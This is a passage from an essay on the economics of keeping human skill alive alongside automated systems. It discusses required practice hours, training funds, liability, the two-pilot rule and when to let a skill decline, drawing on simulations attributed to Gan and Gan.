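Required hours stop a careless firm from undercutting a careful one. The American rules for nuclear reactor operators are strict. Gan and Gan report that operators must work a minimum number of shifts, that those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they can resume, and that everyone takes an operating test each year. But regulators tend to count what is easy to count. American airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days, which is a poor measure of how much they fly by hand. In 2016 government auditors found that the aviation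 regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand.

A shared fund deals with poaching directly, because a firm that hires away trained workers has also helped to pay for their training. British construction firms have paid into one since the 1960s. But Ide's model suggests a problem with paying the same amount per trainee, which rewards firms for taking on as many as possible, even if their mentors are poor. To preserve the benefits identified in the model, the fund would have to pay more for places with good teachers, and somebody would have to judge which teachers are good.

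Liability gives firms more reason to care about failures, whose harm would otherwise fall partly on customers or the public. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from errors keeps so little skill that its people catch 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent at an organisation that bears all of the harm. But full liability isn't enough when the checker is excellent, because human skill adds so little while the checker works that even a fully liable firm keeps very little of it. Requiring that people be able to catch at least half the errors without the checker would raise that firm's costs by about 15 percent. Firms with weaker checkers would pay nothing extra, since they already keep that much skill.

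Liability also tends to fall on the wrong firm. If a worker learns badly at one company and fails ten years later at another, the second company pays. Liability works best where people stay at one firm for most of their careers.

Simulator time suits skills that are specific to one employer's equipment, because the trainee can't easily take them elsewhere. But it has to be paid working time. When the US Navy gave new ships' officers CD-ROMs to study between duties, it shifted the work of training onto people who had no time to spare.

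Kellogg Insight mentions longer periods of low pay after training and government grants or loans as ways for trainees or the public to pay for practice. Rayo prefers better education before the first job, so that beginners start with more skill. Students and taxpayers would share the cost, but universities would have to teach what people used to learn at work. Ide suggests taxes or limits on some uses of entry-level automation, subsidies for junior posts with good mentors, and public support for training like that of hospital residents.

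Large airliners must carry two pilots, so a new co-pilot gets a paid seat beside an experienced captain however much of the flying the autopilot does. Passengers pay for the co-pilot through their fares, and no airline can save money by leaving the seat empty. The rule gives the co-pilot a job and a mentor, but it doesn't ensure practice at flying by hand, which the two pilots can still leave to the autopilot. Few other industries have such a rule, and one that required a second person in every law office or newsroom would be much harder to justify.

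### When to let a skill go

Practice uses time that people could spend on something else, and economists see no reason to preserve a skill just because people once needed it. Suppose a company has 100 supervisors who each practise for 50 hours a year at $100 an hour, which costs $500,000 a year. If supervisors have to take over from the automated system once every two years, and practice cuts the chance of failure from 50 to 10 percent, it prevents one failure every five years. Practice is then worth the money only if a failure costs more than $2.5 million, which is easily true for an airline but not for an office where a failure means a late report.

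The average results of Gan and Gan's simulations support letting some skill decline. The organisation with the best checker has total costs, including training and errors, about 60 percent lower than the one with the weakest checker. Over a long period it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for the other, even though it does worse during failures. Gan and Gan find no general case for giving people as much of the work as possible. A second independent checker, or the ability to suspend the service, can protect people better than a reserve of skill.

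This reasoning is less safe for skills that take a long time to rebuild. If people lose 10 percent of a skill each year and training takes four years, the formula gives a reserve of 1.37 times what the organisation needs. If the skill takes twenty years to rebuild, because the people who could teach it have retired, the reserve rises to 7.4 times, and no workforce can be seven times as skilled as it needs to be. The organisation therefore has to keep training people in such a skill all the time, though it need not train everyone. Keeping a small group doing the work by hand costs far less than keeping the whole workforce in practice, and the group can teach others if the organisation needs the skill again.
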